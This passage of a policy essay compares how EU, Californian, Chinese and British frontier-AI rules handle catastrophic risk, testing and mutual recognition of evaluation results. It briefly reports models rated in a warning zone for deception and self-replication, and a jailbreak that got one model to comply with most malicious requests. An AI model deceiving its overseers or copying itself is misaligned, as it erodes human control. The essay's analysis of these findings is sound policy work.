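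Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must show its compliance in another way. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

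xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it accepted that part of the code promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach." A company that disliked much of European AI regulation therefore accepted the part on catastrophic risk. The prospect of lighter enforcement gave it a reason to do so even if it cared little about the contents.

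No Chinese developer was on the list. Those absent included Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the best-known makers of Chinese open-weight models. The AI Act applies to them if they put models on the EU market, but they have not promised to follow the code's methods.

### One set of tests, several documents

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both Europe and California. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53, covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Both companies keep these documents separate from their voluntary policies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds that do not vary by region.

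A developer can combine the legal texts in one document without much difficulty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53 and existing company policies. A company might still prefer separate documents, so that it promises no more in its SB 53 document than that law requires.

These companies have separate documents for different jurisdictions, but nothing in their frameworks suggests that protection against biological misuse is weaker in California than in Germany. On catastrophic risk, European rules have so far changed what developers assess and report worldwide, as with OpenAI's new manipulation category, more than they have led developers to make European versions of their models.

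OpenAI wanted governments to go further and accept one another's rules. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, August 2025) asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant with state law if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that this would prevent duplicate and inconsistent rules, and that national bodies could run tests involving secret information, which a state could not.

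The request resembles the lobbying that Bradford expected from companies that already follow EU rules, although OpenAI wanted to avoid duplicate work rather than bind its competitors. It also contained a large loophole, because signing the code is only a promise to follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The federal alternative was weaker still, since a voluntary testing agreement need not require a company to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage," meaning that a company picks the easiest regulator.

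California signed SB 53 into law seven weeks later without accepting the EU code as a substitute. The law lets the state's emergency office designate other rules that developers can follow instead of the state's, but only federal rules and only for incident reports.

### What the Chinese documents ask for

China's binding rules for chatbots focus on content, including political content. Its national standard for generative AI has no separate test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control. Three other documents deal with those dangers.

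| | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | AI Safety Commitments | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, and partners, September 2025 | AI Industry Alliance of China, December 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 |
| Risks named | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among many social and political risks | Safety risks in general | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
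| Thresholds | Principles for grading risk | None | "Yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk |
| Testing | Recommended | Companies promise to test for misuse and weaknesses | Tests for each main risk |
| Outside review | No firm duty | No firm duty | Recommended |
| Incident reports | Recommended, without an AI-specific deadline | No deadline | Emergency planning, without a legal deadline |
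| Legal force | Guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The Governance Framework 2.0 carries the most official weight, since the committee drafted it under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. An American or European safety researcher would recognize both concerns. But the framework does not define a capability level at which a developer must stop.

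The industry commitments are closer to a statement of good practice. Seventeen companies signed them at first, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support safety research. They did not promise, as the Seoul signatories did, to set thresholds for severe risks or to withhold a model that crossed one.

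The framework most like those of Western developers comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that trains its own models, and its partner Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. It sets two levels of risk thresholds, called yellow lines and red lines. A model below the yellow lines can follow the normal release process. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and if it crosses a red line, the developer must suspend development or release. On paper, this goes further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which requires a developer to stop, but no law requires companies such as DeepSeek to adopt the framework.

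China does have shorter deadlines for some incidents. Since November 2025 it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and within one hour for critical infrastructure. Those rules apply when an attack damages a network in China, so they would not cover a test showing that a model can explain how to make a nerve agent.

### What Chinese developers have tested

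Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its framework to a range of Chinese and American models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. These results are well over a year old, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous today's models are, but they show that a Chinese institute has tested for the same kinds of danger as Western developers and published the results.

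Commercial developers have disclosed less. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety tests and described R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding separate risk controls improved the result. The tests mostly covered harmful content and resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They did not amount to a public framework stating which capabilities would stop a release.

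The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, a D, and DeepSeek and Alibaba a D–. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. But xAI also got a D and Meta a D–, so the gap between the best and worst American companies was as large as the gap between the best American companies and the Chinese ones. The index relies heavily on public documents, so a company that tests privately would score lower than its practices deserve.

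Moonshot took a more concrete step in October 2026, when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one is still far more capable at hacking.

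The method suits an open-weight model because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. Moonshot also gave up some performance that security professionals would have found useful, which is evidence that competition does not always prevent a Chinese developer from limiting a model. This is only one case, and a reduction of 9.5 points would not necessarily be enough under a Western developer's framework or the Shanghai framework.

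American officials have tested Chinese models themselves. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing center, reported that a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek because it could download the model. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win customers from China, so the result would be more convincing if a Chinese or neutral laboratory replicated it.

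### From agreement on paper to accepted results

Two governments can agree that developers should test for biological risk and still use tests whose results can't be compared. One might ask the model multiple-choice questions about viruses, while the other measures how much it helps novices in a laboratory. With a shared method, both would know what a score meant. Accepting each other's results goes further, because each regulator then relies on tests it did not run. European and American medicines regulators accept many of each other's drug factory inspections, but the leading AI powers have no such arrangement for tests of dangerous capabilities.

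| Body or proposal | Who takes part | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC committee on AI | Standards bodies from China, the US and Europe, among others | Common standards for managing risk |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten members, including the US and EU but not China | Joint trials of test methods |
| American testing before release | CAISI and five American developers | Tests for the US government |
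| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | No common test for dangerous capabilities |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain to the G20, which includes all three blocs | Four principles, with proposed standards to follow |

The AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, is one of the few places where Chinese, American and European experts work on the same texts. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should manage AI risks, but it does not set a threshold for dangerous knowledge of viruses in a model. European standards bodies won't fill this gap soon, because their current work mainly concerns high-risk systems such as hiring tools (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*).

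Developers that sign the EU code may be able to rely on international standards that cover its duties, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. If someone wrote a good standard for testing biological risk, it could therefore enter both systems without a new law.

The safety institutes have done more on testing methods. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, consists of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same Meta model to see how differences in method affected the results. The American and British institutes also jointly tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release in 2024.

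In February 2025, China created its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which does not belong to the network. Chinese researchers can read what the network publishes but do not take part in its joint tests, where experts discover when two laboratories have given a model different tools or counted its answers differently.

Christoph thinks the network's members could make their results usable across borders without agreeing on how safe a model must be. Every test report would state which version the evaluators tested, what access they had, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, which statistics they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether a test done for the AI Office met its own requirements. Christoph warns that without a common format, a developer might prepare five different packages for five regulators.

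American testing before release could supply some of those results. In 2026 the White House considered requiring models to be proven safe before release, but it kept the scheme voluntary. The tests concentrate on national security, so the most useful details may be secret. The EU code lets developers redact their reports to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. An American company could therefore follow the code and still withhold the results that matter most to European regulators. This is the most plausible way for American and European rules on catastrophic risk to conflict.

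In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a wider body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The proposal has different priorities, emphasizing access to AI for developing countries as well as governance. The organization could one day coordinate tests, but if the United States stayed outside it and China stayed outside the safety institutes' network, each country would have its own forum for deciding what a good test is.

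Britain is trying to bring both into the same agreement. On 30 November 2026, as announced in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It has four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
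- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The principle on independent experts is the most demanding, since California and New York do not require outside review. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so Britain is asking others to accept checks it does not yet require at home.

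Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The G20's most recent text on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), agreed in North Carolina in September, has a different emphasis, opening with productivity, competitiveness and growth.

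Other governments are pursuing similar plans. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, despite American opposition to international regulation, the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. EU leaders hope the Democrats' victory in Congress will make a global agreement easier, though the Commission's president expects it to take time (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So far these are only proposals for agreement, and none obliges a government to accept another's test.

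### How a split could make AI more or less safe

Separate standards could keep other governments from recognizing a danger that one has already found. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that a model could design a new pathogen, American officials might not learn how it ran the test, or might dismiss the warning as an attempt to slow a competitor. Incident reports are also divided. The AI Office, California's emergency office and Chinese regulators each receive different information, so a pattern that would be obvious across all the reports may look like a single accident to each of them.

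Developers also find it harder to trust one another when their tests can't be compared. Several companies' frameworks allow them to relax their safeguards, or to avoid a delay, when competitors are less careful. A company that cannot judge a foreign competitor's tests may wrongly assume that the competitor is less careful and act on that assumption.

The EU code already ties Western security to models released elsewhere. It exempts developers from its security duties for any model less capable than one that anyone can download. Those duties normally include protection against a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. When Moonshot or another developer releases a stronger open-weight model, it can free some European and American models from these duties. The exemption makes sense for each model on its own, because a thief gains little by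 stealing something weaker than a free download. But it lets the least cautious developer of open-weight models partly decide how much protection the code requires.

A common standard can also be too weak. CSIS finds that after California passed SB 53, New York and Massachusetts moved quickly toward the same narrower duties, and calls this a possible "lock-in effect." New York's earlier draft had been stricter. Illinois kept compulsory outside evaluation, which lets other states see whether it works, and no state would have tried it if all had first agreed on California's version.

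Different tests can also catch different dangers. In an invented example, two blocs each have a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, and one test's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. The share of dangerous models that reach the public depends on what happens after a failure:

| Rule for release | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|
| Both blocs use the same test | 20% |
| A model must pass both tests | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
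| Passing either test is enough | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |

Real tests share some blind spots, so the differences would be smaller than in the example, but variety still helps only if a failure in one bloc counts in the other. Open-weight models are closest to the last row, since a developer that satisfies one government can publish a model that people everywhere can download. For models that a developer hosts itself, the EU code comes closest to making failures count across borders. Developers must give the AI Office all test results that matter for understanding a model's risks, so a failed American test should appear in the European report, unless American law keeps it secret.
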